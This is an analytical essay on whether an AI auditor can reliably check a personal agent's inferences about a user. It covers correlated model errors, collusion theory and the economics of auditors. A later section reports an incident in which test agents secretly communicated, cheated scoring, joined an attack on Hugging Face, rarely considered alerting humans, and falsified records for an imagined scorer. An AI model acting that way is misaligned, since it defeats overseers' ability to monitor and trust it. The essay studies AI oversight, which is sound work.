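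Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet whose agent can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued, and in March 2026 a federal judge temporarily barred the agent from Amazon's site. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on 4 August. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*, this was the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms. The court found that Amazon was unlikely to prove a breach of the federal computer-hacking law because the users, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon through the agent. It added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports.

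Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). But the ruling concerned only the temporary ban. The lawsuit can continue in San Francisco (Engadget, *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*).

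The court's reasoning favours Mara. If a shopper who sends an agent to Amazon is the one accessing Amazon, then Mara is the one accessing her vendor when she sends an auditor there. But the court relied on Comet needing a user's direction, so an auditor that logs in every night unprompted might be in a weaker position than one she starts herself.

The ruling also doesn't require a vendor to give the auditor access. A vendor's terms of service may forbid automated access, and the vendor could close Mara's account for breaking them or block the auditor by technical means. Amazon complained that Perplexity had disguised its agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. Mara's auditor would also have to choose whether to identify itself. Doing so would make it easy to block, but hiding would give the vendor a better argument for keeping it out.

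## Whether the two systems make the same mistakes

Suppose Mara's auditor gets all the access it needs. It reads the same three conversations from March, concludes that she puts her father before any job, and reports that the agent's inference looks sound. Two systems from two companies now make the same wrong claim, and she will probably trust it more than she did when only the agent made it.

The two systems may have *correlated errors*, meaning they tend to go wrong on the same cases, even if nobody arranged for them to.

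### What correlated errors cost

Say the agent is wrong about a share *p* of its inferences, and the auditor, judging the same inferences, is wrong about a share *q*. If their errors are independent, both are wrong about a share *pq*. If their errors have a correlation of φ, the share is

pq + φ√(p(1−p)q(1−q)).

A φ of 0 means the errors are unrelated. If the two systems are equally accurate, a φ of 1 means they are wrong on exactly the same cases. When each is wrong 20% of the time, both are wrong on 4% of cases if φ is 0 and 13.6% if φ is 0.6. For 100 yes-or-no inferences about Mara, these rates give the following results.

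| Out of 100 inferences | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's mistakes that the auditor catches | 16 | 6.4 |
| Agent's mistakes that the auditor shares | 4 | 13.6 |
| Correct inferences that the auditor wrongly disputes | 16 | 6.4 |
| Share of agreed inferences that are wrong | 5.9% | 15.6% |

Even at 0.6, the auditor catches about a third of the agent's mistakes, and it raises fewer false alarms. But its approval is very weak evidence that an inference is correct. Without an auditor, Mara should expect 20% of the inferences to be wrong, and she should still expect nearly 16% of the ones the auditor agrees with to be wrong (last row).

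The table covers only yes-or-no questions, where two wrong answers are always the same. Most questions about a person have more than two possible answers, so Mara can see a disagreement when the two systems make different mistakes. The agent might predict that she would decline the interview because of her father, while the auditor predicts that she would decline because she is tired of her profession. Both predictions are wrong and lead to the same verdict, but the reasons differ, so an auditor that compares reasons as well as verdicts will find more disagreements.

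### How often separately built systems fail together

Software engineers once hoped to make programs safer by having several teams write the same program independently and using the majority answer. John Knight and Nancy Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986) tested whether programs written this way fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from one specification, and Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million random test cases. Every version was right in more than 99% of cases, but two or more versions failed together in 1,255 of them, far more often than would be expected if their errors were independent. Some students had separately made equivalent mistakes in the same tricky piece of geometry.

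The students hadn't copied from one another. Some cases were just harder than others, and people working alone stumbled in the same places.

Language models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used data from two public leaderboards to count how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

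| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, when both err | If they picked wrong answers at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same developer overlapped more, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. On Helm, though, accuracy mattered much more. Two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same wrong answer about 74% of the time, even if different companies had made them. Mistakes in the answer key may explain some of this, since good models would all give the right answer and be marked wrong. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues found no public statement of any connection between the two.

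Mara can't assume that an auditor from another company will make errors independent of the agent's. Choosing the most accurate model available may even increase the overlap between their errors.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a more careful measure. An older measure, error consistency, asks only whether two models are right and wrong on the same questions, so two models that are always wrong in different ways get a perfect score for similarity. The newer one, CAPA, counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability that each model gives to each answer. It then removes the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

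(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A score of 0 means that the two models agree no more often than independent models of the same accuracy would. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

Nine models also served as judges, a role closer to an auditor's job. They marked other models' written answers to exam questions without seeing the correct ones. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled its own, even after allowing for how accurate those models were. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67% of the time. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.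 An auditor that resembles Mara's agent will probably favor the agent's conclusions in the same way.

### What a third opinion adds

If two models share so many errors, Mara might consult several more. A standard formula gives the number of independent opinions that *n* correlated ones are worth when somebody averages them:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between any two opinions' errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, provides a figure to put into it. Three models (GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all of which had since been settled. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77.

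At a correlation of 0.77, two models are equivalent to about 1.13 independent opinions and three to 1.18. Spiro's figure for three is about 1.3, but the formula gives that result only for an unlimited number of models.

The 0.77 reflects the outcomes as well as how alike the models are, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who knew nothing and always answered something close to 50% would have almost perfectly correlated errors, even if they had nothing else in common.

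That explanation can't fully account for these results. All three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which looks like a shared bias. The outcomes were also at least partly predictable, since the site's human forecasters did much better. Their Brier score (an average of squared errors, where lower is better) was 0.084, against 0.161 for the best model. However, these models are old, and they answered without looking anything up.

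Mara's agent and her auditor could share both kinds of error. They may both tend to assume that people in her position put family first, and both may have no record that her cousin has moved in.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested getting a second opinion from a different kind of system, a "decision model", which chooses from a fixed list of answers and writes no text. It compared two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. All of them graded essays, chatbot replies and similar material that people had already rated.

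Rao and Callison-Burch took the 12 mistakes that Jev had made most confidently on each of seven sets of material. The three language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%), compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive language models repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident mistakes. Juries, which pooled several systems' verdicts, did not reliably beat the best single judge.

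People don't always agree about the right grade, which weakens the result. Of Jev's 72 confident mistakes on material with several human raters, 62 were on cases where the raters disagreed. Rao and Callison-Burch also suspect that the raters followed conventions that were missing from the systems' instructions. But that would make the comparison with Mara closer, because much of what matters to her is also unwritten.

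### Why separate companies build similar models

One likely cause is that all large language models learn from much the same public text, including what people online have written about daughters and ageing fathers. Another is that developers train them in similar ways, particularly by rewarding answers that human raters like. Spiro suggests both explanations but doesn't test them. In a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues found that the trend towards similar errors was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Changing the network's basic design didn't seem to be enough to prevent it.

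Some models are also trained on other models' output. The Decider builds on a model from Alibaba's Qwen family, but its published training code uses an OpenAI model to label artificial examples. Perplexity doesn't say how many. One of the language models in the experiment is from the same generation of OpenAI models. A customer who chose the Decider to avoid OpenAI would have no reason to suspect that an OpenAI model was used in its training.

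The last cause is that both systems read the same evidence about the person, which would be true even if the two companies shared nothing. A human or an AI that knew only what Mara typed in March could reasonably conclude that she wouldn't leave her father.

### Whether this holds for judgements about people

Exam questions and forecasts have correct answers that many people know or will learn. A personal agent's task is closer to that of a *digital twin*, a language model that researchers set up to answer as a particular person would.

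Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built digital twins of about 1,800 Americans from each person's answers to more than 500 questions. In 19 new studies, they asked the people and their twins the same questions and compared the answers on 164 measures. The correlation between a person's answers and their twin's averaged only about 0.20.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers differed by an average of 0.25 from those of the people they were meant to copy. They differed by only 0.18 from the same model's answers when it was given no personal information, and by 0.13 from those of a twin given only a person's demographics. On average, the twins' answers were closer to a stereotype than to the person's own. Twins built on newer models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek did no better overall.

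Twins also did worse on questions where one answer sounds more respectable than the others, apparently because they tended to give that answer. This is a bad sign for Mara, because "my father comes first" is an answer people approve of.

Later work is more encouraging. In the current version of *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. Claude Opus 5.5 then predicted their answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes.

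| Basis of the prediction | Answers matched |
| --- | --- |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| The person's demographics | 60.4% |
| The person's survey answers on other questions | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers together | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

When the model was given both the interview and the survey answers, its predictions matched the person 73% of the time and matched a simulation given no information about the person 64% of the time. Detailed information can therefore make a model rely less on its assumptions about a typical person. A personal agent that has read years of someone's mail may have at least as much information about them as these simulations did.

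The improvement didn't extend to five economic games with real payments, where the simulations with the most information about a person predicted their choices no better than the group's average did. Mara's decision about the interview also had something at stake, so what she had said about her life may have been a poor guide to it.

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that models' predictions of people's personality scores mostly stayed close to the population average or to the model's own default, with GPT-4 as a partial exception. Predicting the average for everyone gives a low error for most people, so a low average error doesn't show that a model's predictions reflect anything specific to the individual.

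When Mara's two systems are uncertain about her, both may fall back on assumptions about a typical person. If their assumptions are the same, they will make the same mistake whenever she isn't typical. The evidence on whether systems share these assumptions is mixed.

- **Guesses from neutral questions.** Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DAIQ*, gave 18 models 212 questions that revealed nothing about the asker, such as what to know before going on a cruise, and told them to infer the asker's demographics. Most of them guessed often, and they mostly guessed male, White, urban, well off and highly educated. Two models that nearly always guess "White" and "urban" must usually make the same mistake about a Black user in the countryside. But GPT-5 almost always declined to guess, and instructions that encouraged the other models to decline made them guess much less.
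- **Unsupported claims about users.** Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented users and set them tasks such as describing the user's apartment. Between 35% and 49% of each model's claims about the users went beyond the evidence. All 12 models overreached more with users who fitted a stereotype than with users who defied one (45% against 37% on average).
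- **Written profiles.** Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, asked four models to write profiles of individuals. All four consistently linked certain traits with certain groups.
- **Social media accounts.** The three models in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) all seemed to rely mainly on names to work out a user's gender. One of them never classified any account as female, so it would have disagreed with a better model about nearly every woman.

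The tasks in Sun and colleagues' study encourage models to invent details, so the rates of unsupported claims are probably higher than in ordinary use. About three in four of those claims had no basis at all, and the rest were stereotypes. An auditor may be able to catch many of the baseless claims by comparing two models, because models that invent an apartment for someone will often invent different ones. The comparison won't reveal a stereotype that both models share, such as the assumption that a nurse is a woman.

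None of these studies directly tested whether different vendors' models make the same wrong inference about the same real person, and there seems to be no published test of this. The closest evidence comes from another part of Kim and colleagues' study, in which 20 models rated how well CVs matched job advertisements. For models of average accuracy from different companies, deviations from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. This figure has the same weakness as Spiro's, because both models' deviations are measured from the same human rating. Suitability for a job is also easier to judge from a document than what someone would want on reflection.

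Researchers could fairly easily test this directly. They could give the interviews that Park and colleagues collected to several vendors' models and count how often two models gave the same wrong answer about the same person. Until somebody does this, it seems sensible to assume that the overlap in mistakes is large, especially where Mara differs from most people in her position.

### Choosing an auditor for its differences

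The formula at the start of this section implies that a less accurate auditor can be the better one. Suppose Mara can choose between an auditor that is wrong 20% of the time, whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 with her agent's, and one that is wrong 30% of the time, with a correlation of 0.2. Of the agent's 20 mistakes per 100 inferences, the first auditor shares 13.6 and catches 6.4, while the second shares 9.7 and catches 10.3.

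However, the second auditor raises more false alarms. It disputes about 20 correct inferences in every 100, while the first disputes 6. That might be acceptable if Mara only hears about the inferences that could do her serious harm.

The user couldn't work out these correlations herself or infer them from a company's name. But the independent tests with invented people suggested earlier could also measure how often each auditor repeats each agent's mistakes.

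### Different evidence

The easiest cause of shared mistakes to remove is that both systems are missing the same information, because the user can give the auditor evidence the agent hasn't seen. Park and colleagues' results suggest that the kind of evidence matters more than the amount. Deleting 80% of each interview lowered accuracy by only 2.3 points, while adding survey answers to a full interview raised it by 3.4.

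Mara's auditor might therefore gain less from another year of chats with the agent than from her old calendar, her messages to friends, or a few questions she answers only for the auditor. An email about her cousin would have been enough. But the auditor would then hold more of her secrets than the agent does. A gain of three points is also useful but modest, so extra evidence won't remove a bias that both models already had.

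### A different task

If Mara asks the auditor whether she puts family before career, an auditor similar to the agent will tend to give the same answer as the agent. She could instead ask it to find every message since March that mentions work, travel or her father's care. Even an auditor that would judge Mara exactly as the agent does could find the job alerts she requested in May.

Searching for contrary evidence is a different task from giving a verdict, because it produces a list of messages that Mara can open and judge for herself. Rao and Callison-Burch asked their language models only for verdicts. The models repeated about 95% of Jev's confident mistakes, even when the researchers varied the amount of reasoning and had them judge the criteria separately or together. In Xu's leak tests, described earlier, models did far better when they were told exactly what to check.

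Nobody seems to have measured whether such a search makes two models' errors less alike. It could fail because the auditor has to recognise that a message is relevant, and a model that assumes daughters do the caring may overlook an email about a cousin who has moved in. A fixed list of things to look for, such as any change in who lives with her father, would make that less likely.

### Checks that don't use a language model

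A short program that counts how many months the evidence covers does not rely on assumptions about daughters. It would show that all the evidence for "puts family before career" dates from March, regardless of how two language models rated the claim.

Conventional statistics can also do more than this. Park and colleagues trained a set of decision trees, which involve no language model, on other participants' answers. The trees predicted people's survey answers correctly 72.6% of the time, almost the same as Claude's 72.8%. However, they had seen how a thousand other people answered the same questions, and an auditor working for one person wouldn't have that data. The trees might also make the same mistakes as Claude, since both have to guess about unusual people from more typical ones. Jev and the language models are wrong in the same places despite being built quite differently.

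A friend or a sister may be a better check than any of these. She knows Mara from more than her email, and she may remember what Mara was like before March. But she will have her own biases, and Mara may not want her to read the file.

### Questions for the person

Mara is the only one who can say what she wants without inferring it from her messages. People aren't perfectly consistent. The participants repeated only 79.5% of their survey answers after two weeks, but the best predictions from their interviews matched fewer.

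An auditor would naturally ask her about the inferences on which it disagrees with the agent. Correlated errors are a reason to ask about some of the inferences they agree on too, because all the shared mistakes are among those. If she checked 20 of them, chosen at random, and the rate of shared mistakes was the 15.6% in the earlier table, she would find about three wrong on average. She would have only about a 3% chance of finding none, so finding none would be real evidence that the two systems understand her fairly well, which she couldn't get by comparing systems with each other, however many she used.

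The timing of the questions also matters. If the auditor had asked Mara in March whether she would leave her father for a job, she might have said no, and both systems would have taken that as confirmation. The auditor would have needed to ask again in May, when she began looking at jobs in other cities.

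## Whether the two systems could collude

Collusion here means that the two systems, or their owners, act together to hide something from the user that the auditor should report. An auditor can collude even if its judgement is fine. For example, Mara's auditor might notice that the agent's claim that she "puts family before career" rests on three conversations from March, and still not tell her.

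Collusion would look the same to Mara as a blind spot that the auditor shares with the agent, because either way she gets a report with no objections. If the auditor has found the mistake and is withholding it, giving the auditor or its maker a better reason to report it could help. But no reward will help if the auditor missed the mistake because it has the same blind spot as the agent.

Independent testers could try to distinguish leniency from a blind spot by giving the auditor the same file twice, labelled once as the work of Mara's vendor and once as the work of a company with no ties to the auditor's maker. If the auditor reports the mistake only under the second label, it can evidently detect the mistake and is being lenient towards her vendor. If it misses the mistake both times, it probably has a blind spot, though it might also be lenient towards AI agents in general. The testers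 could check for that by presenting the file a third time, as notes by a human assistant.

### Three routes to the same silence

The agent's vendor might pay the auditor's maker, or offer it easy access to users' data, in return for lenient reports. Neither program would need any information about the deal, because the maker could instruct the auditor to skip "speculative" matters, such as what a user would want for her family.

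The agent and the auditor might cooperate even though neither owner wants them to. For example, an auditor that tends to treat other AI systems as colleagues might not report a mistake that would make the agent look bad.

The agent may also influence the auditor through its notes, which the auditor reads and which may argue a case. A note that "Mara has made clear many times that family comes first" could persuade the auditor to accept the claim without checking how often she said it. "Collusion" is a loose word for this, since the auditor isn't a willing partner, but Mara loses the same information as she would if the two systems had colluded deliberately. The text may not have to be persuasive. The superego agent described earlier at first obeyed an instruction that its testers had hidden in a constitution.

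### The price of an honest supervisor

Economists' standard model of a bribable supervisor comes from Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). It has an owner, a worker and a supervisor. The worker knows whether conditions make the job easy or hard, but the owner doesn't. If the job is easy and the owner never finds out, the worker can put in less effort and still get paid as if it were hard. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof that the job is easy, and can hide this proof but can't forge it. The worker therefore has a reason to pay the supervisor to hide it.

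Suppose the worker gains *G* if the proof stays hidden. The worker would pay up to *G* for that, but a secret payment usually loses some of its value on the way. The two sides may have to disguise it as something else, or pay in favours that are worth less than cash. If a share *k* of the value survives, the best possible bribe is worth *kG* to the supervisor. The owner can therefore prevent the deal by making sure that

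reward for reporting ≥ kG.

If *G* is $100 and *k* is 0.6, the reward has to be at least $60. The owner pays it only when the supervisor produces proof. If that happens one time in five, the average cost is $12.

The share *k* is a simplification from Tirole's later work. In the 1986 model, the difficulty is that the supervisor dislikes risk, and a reward for finding proof makes the supervisor's income uncertain. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) connects the two versions by deriving the losses on a side payment from the colluders' attitudes to risk. It finds that these losses depend on how much is at stake, so *k* isn't a fixed number.

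The model applies most directly to a deal between the two systems' owners, because companies can pay each other. Suppose that news of a serious fault would cost Mara's vendor $10 million and that 80% of a secret payment's value survives. The vendor could then offer the auditor's maker a payment worth up to $8 million to it, so the maker must be at least that much better off reporting the fault. Mara's subscription fee is too small to make that difference. If the maker has 100,000 customers who each pay $100 a year, and would lose a year's income from them if they learned of the deal, it risks losing $10 million. But that would deter it only if it thought it had at least an 80% chance of getting caught, which seems unlikely.

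Competition between auditors would make collusion much harder. If auditors from four makers would each find the fault, the vendor has to bribe all four to stay silent, and the amount that each must stand to gain by reporting it falls from *kG* to *kG*/4, or $2 million. This doesn't help if all four share a blind spot and miss the fault, because the vendor then doesn't need to bribe anyone.

In another kind of deal, the worker pays the supervisor to stop looking. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extended Tirole's model to include this deal and found that the owner can ignore it if supervision is likely to produce information at low cost. An AI auditor can read a 60-line file cheaply, so its maker wouldn't save much by having it skip the work. Mara could also catch an idle auditor with the false entries suggested earlier, though they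 would be less useful against an auditor that reports most mistakes and hides one kind.

A cheaper deterrent is to reward the supervisor for walking out of a side deal and reporting the offer and what it learned. Leonardo Felli, an economist at the London School of Economics, points out that the party with something to hide reveals information when it negotiates such a deal. The reward therefore makes it dangerous to offer one. This suggests that Mara's auditor should report any passage in the agent's files that seems to address a reviewer, even if nothing else in the files looks wrong.

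### What software could be paid with

An AI system has no bank account, so it is less obvious what the reward and the bribe would be if the agent and the auditor colluded without their owners' involvement.

The closest thing to a reward for the auditor is training, in which its maker can run it on files that contain known mistakes and adjust the model towards answers that expose them. Once the maker releases the auditor, thanking it generally won't change the model. Mara can only instruct it to report everything, or replace it. Because the training happens before the auditor checks her agent, she has to hope that the habits it learned still hold.

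Rewarding the auditor for every challenge would be a bad idea, because it could earn the reward by quibbling. The supervisor in Tirole's model doesn't raise this problem because it can't invent proof. It would be safer to reward only challenges that testers can verify, such as one that cites an email the agent overlooked.

*G* is also hard to identify, because software has no obvious stake in whether Mara finds out that it misjudged her. But a vendor may train its agent on signs of user satisfaction, and users who receive fewer challenges may be more satisfied. That training could favour notes that discourage challenges, even if nobody intends this and the agent has no plan.

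An agent could bribe the auditor by offering to help with the auditor's task, or to be lenient if it ever reviews the auditor's work. A promise of a later favour is worth nothing to an auditor that keeps no memory between audits, so *k* would be close to zero for that kind of bribe.

All of this assumes the auditor needs a bribe to collude. If it already tends to protect other AI systems, the reward has to outweigh that tendency as well, and a formula based only on side payments will set it too low.

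### Drexler, Yudkowsky and much smarter systems

Most of the argument about collusion between AI systems concerns systems far more capable than people. The engineer Eric Drexler thinks people can get trustworthy answers from such systems without trusting any one of them, by having some propose answers and others criticise them. The usual objection is that the systems would all collude against humans. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), Drexler replies that collusion is fragile under conditions that engineers can create. He made the same argument in an earlier technical report.

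He argues that collusion is easier when only a few similar systems have to take part, when they can communicate freely, when they interact repeatedly and see what the others did, and when they all know these conditions hold. It is harder when there are many systems with different histories and opposed objectives, when a single defector can spoil the plan, and when each system makes one decision with little information about the others. He adds that designers have reasons besides preventing collusion to build systems this way, since varied critics catch more mistakes and a fixed model with no memory gives more stable results.

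Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, answered Drexler in a 2022 online discussion. He thinks it is arrogant to expect that people can set 20 AI systems against one another if the systems are much smarter than their supervisors and would all do better by cooperating. He argues that each system could work out how the others reason and cooperate with those likely to reciprocate. People couldn't join such an agreement because they can't predict the systems well enough.

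He allowed that two systems with exactly opposite goals might betray each other, but doubted that anyone could build them with current methods. Goals that merely conflict aren't enough. Suppose Mara's auditor gains 1 point for exposing a mistake and the agent loses 1. They have nothing to bargain over. But now suppose that each bad report carries a 30% chance that Mara will give up on AI helpers and drop both systems, which would cost each of them 5 points. The auditor then expects to lose 1.5 points in order to gain 1, and both systems do better if it says nothing. (The same holds for their makers, which is a reason to sell the auditor separately from the agent and to let it work with any agent.)

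Drexler answered that he was claiming only that some arrangements resist collusion. Refuting that would require showing that every arrangement fails, and he thought dismissing a promising approach called for something close to a theorem. Yudkowsky said a formal proof was unlikely. He also worried that systems built to catch one another's deceptions would have to spend their time thinking about deception, and said he would rather build one system that thinks only about a narrow engineering problem.

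Drexler's logic seems right. Nobody has shown that smart systems always collude, so it would be a mistake to abandon the whole approach on that assumption. But Mara needs to know whether her particular arrangement resists collusion, and his claim doesn't establish that. Yudkowsky's argument is also weaker against her auditor than against Drexler's plan, because it depends on systems much smarter than their supervisors. He accepted that relatively weak AI systems could end up not cooperating with each other. He doubted that such systems could protect the world from stronger ones, but Mara only wants hers to check a file.

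### One agent and one auditor make a pair

davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), takes a position between the two. (This is the pen name of the researcher David Dalrymple.) He finds Drexler convincing that good design can make collusion very unlikely, but thinks it takes large ensembles of systems. For two players without constraints, he sides with Yudkowsky, and expects the probability of collusion to approach 1 as the systems become more superintelligent.

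His example of a two-player game is debate, a training method that *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed. Two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One wins and the other loses, so they should be about as opposed as two systems can be. If davidad is right that even these two would eventually collude, a personal agent and its auditor, whose interests are less clearly opposed, should be no less likely to collude at that level of ability.

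The proposal in its basic form pairs one agent with one auditor, which is the structure davidad trusts least. But he was writing about pairs without constraints, and Mara can impose some. The table compares Drexler's conditions with her case.

| What makes collusion harder | Mara's agent and one auditor | What might help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Many systems have to join in | There are only two | A second auditor from another developer |
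| One defector can spoil it | True, if the auditor can reach her | Reports that don't pass through the vendor's app |
| Different histories and opposed objectives | Opposed jobs, perhaps similar training | An auditor trained to find planted mistakes |
| Few channels between the systems | The agent writes much of what the auditor reads | Files that go one way, with no reply to the agent |
| One-off decisions | Audits may repeat every month | An auditor that starts each audit afresh |
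| Little shared knowledge | Each may be able to tell that the other exists | Audits at irregular times |

The pair does well on the second condition, because an honest auditor can expose the agent without help. But if the auditor fails, no one else will expose the agent. A second auditor would help, though probably not if it were a copy of the first. Drexler says that designers sometimes have to treat copies as a single source of information.

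Some of these measures would make the auditor less useful. An auditor that starts afresh won't have a record of what Mara has already explained about her cousin, so she would need to keep a short file of her corrections for it to read. If the auditor can't reply to the agent, Mara has to pass on its challenges. The auditor can still send test requests to a disposable copy of the agent, because deleting the copy also deletes anything it learned from them.

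### What agents did when they could talk to one another

The best evidence on spontaneous cooperation comes from a test of hacking skill that OpenAI ran on tens of thousands of agents in July 2026. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but some found a way to exchange messages, and a group of them went on to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six unpaid days at OpenAI investigating. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

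Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they worked together on ways to cheat the test. They shared discoveries freely, often with no benefit to their own task. Some took risks that were likely to make them fail because the result would be useful to the others. In a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour, an AI classifier found that 97 wanted information about how the test was scored, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group.

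The agents helped strangers who could not repay them, and some did so just before their own runs ended. Bribery wouldn't explain much of that behavior. If an auditor were similarly inclined to help Mara's agent, the agent wouldn't need to offer it anything.

The agents also very rarely considered telling a person. Wijk and colleagues searched all of their roughly 1,300 transcripts and found three to six cases in which an agent thought about alerting humans, and none in which it tried. Many agents had recognised that the group's actions were outside their task or unethical. This is evidence against the idea that one defector will spoil a conspiracy, since there were over a thousand potential defectors.

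Nevertheless, there are several reasons not to apply these results directly to an auditor.

- About 95% of the agents involved ran on one research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. They had similar tasks and could talk freely. Apart from the large number of systems, these are largely the conditions that Drexler says favour collusion.
- An OpenAI researcher said that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, so their helpfulness may owe something to that training. The investigation didn't look into this.
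- None of them had the job of reporting on the others. An AI analysis of the few that considered alerting humans found that they mainly thought it wasn't their task or saw no easy way to do it. Mara's auditor would have both the task and a way to reach her.

The agents didn't always cooperate. One judged the attack malicious and stayed out of it. In another case, an agent asked the group for permission to email a real person and request access to some data. A second agent objected that this would be improper, and the first seems to have dropped the idea. So one AI system restrained another when asked for its opinion, though both were helping with an attack at the time.

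### When an AI reviews another agent's account

The investigators had far too many transcripts to read themselves, so they had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol read them and report what the other agents had done. This is much closer to an auditor's job than anything the agents under investigation were doing. It was also a difficult case, because some of the transcripts came from the same model as the reviewers.

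The reviewers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it about misconduct, and the investigators noticed no specific lies. Wijk and colleagues caution that they might have missed some, and that reading about agents helping one another could have made a reviewer more inclined to do the same.

They did notice that the reviewers often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, without questioning it. They worry this made the summaries too charitable about the agents' reasoning and deception. Better instructions helped somewhat, but they still think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the reviewers' errors.

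This is similar to what Goel and colleagues found, that AI judges give higher marks to models whose errors resemble their own, but the cause may be different. A reviewer could pick up an agent's point of view by reading pages of its reasoning, whichever company made the agent. Mara's auditor would face the same risk if it read a long explanation of why the agent had declined the interview before reading her messages itself.

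The agents in the incident also believed that an automated scorer would read their records, and many tried to make those records look acceptable to it. The scorer they imagined wasn't in use. At least 96 transcripts contained deliberate falsifications, though all those the investigators found were small and obvious tests. Wijk and colleagues found much less evidence of attempts to deceive people. That is only partly reassuring for Mara, because her auditor would be an automated reader of her agent's records.

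Mara's agent would have far less reason to falsify anything than agents facing an impossible test. Still, the order in which the auditor reads things could matter. It could start with her mail and calendar, taken directly from those accounts, and write down what they suggest about her and the interview before opening the agent's notes to compare. If its view changed after reading the notes, it would have to cite the message that changed it, and an explanation from the agent wouldn't count. Testers could measure whether reading the accounts first makes an auditor less charitable by giving it the same files in both orders.

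## Who builds the auditor and who pays for it

Whoever builds Mara's auditor needs an income. The best evidence on how an auditor's income affects its reports comes from a field experiment on factory pollution in India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants must have a private firm audit them every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and smoke, and sends a report to the state regulator. Under the ordinary system, the plant chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they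 reported.

The two-year experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. A randomly chosen half stayed under the ordinary system, while the researchers and the regulator changed four things for the other half.

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
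- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the most accurate half 52,500.

Towards the end, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the ordinary system, where the auditors had no warning that anyone might check.

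| | Ordinary system | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Dust readings just under the limit, according to the auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just under the limit, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |

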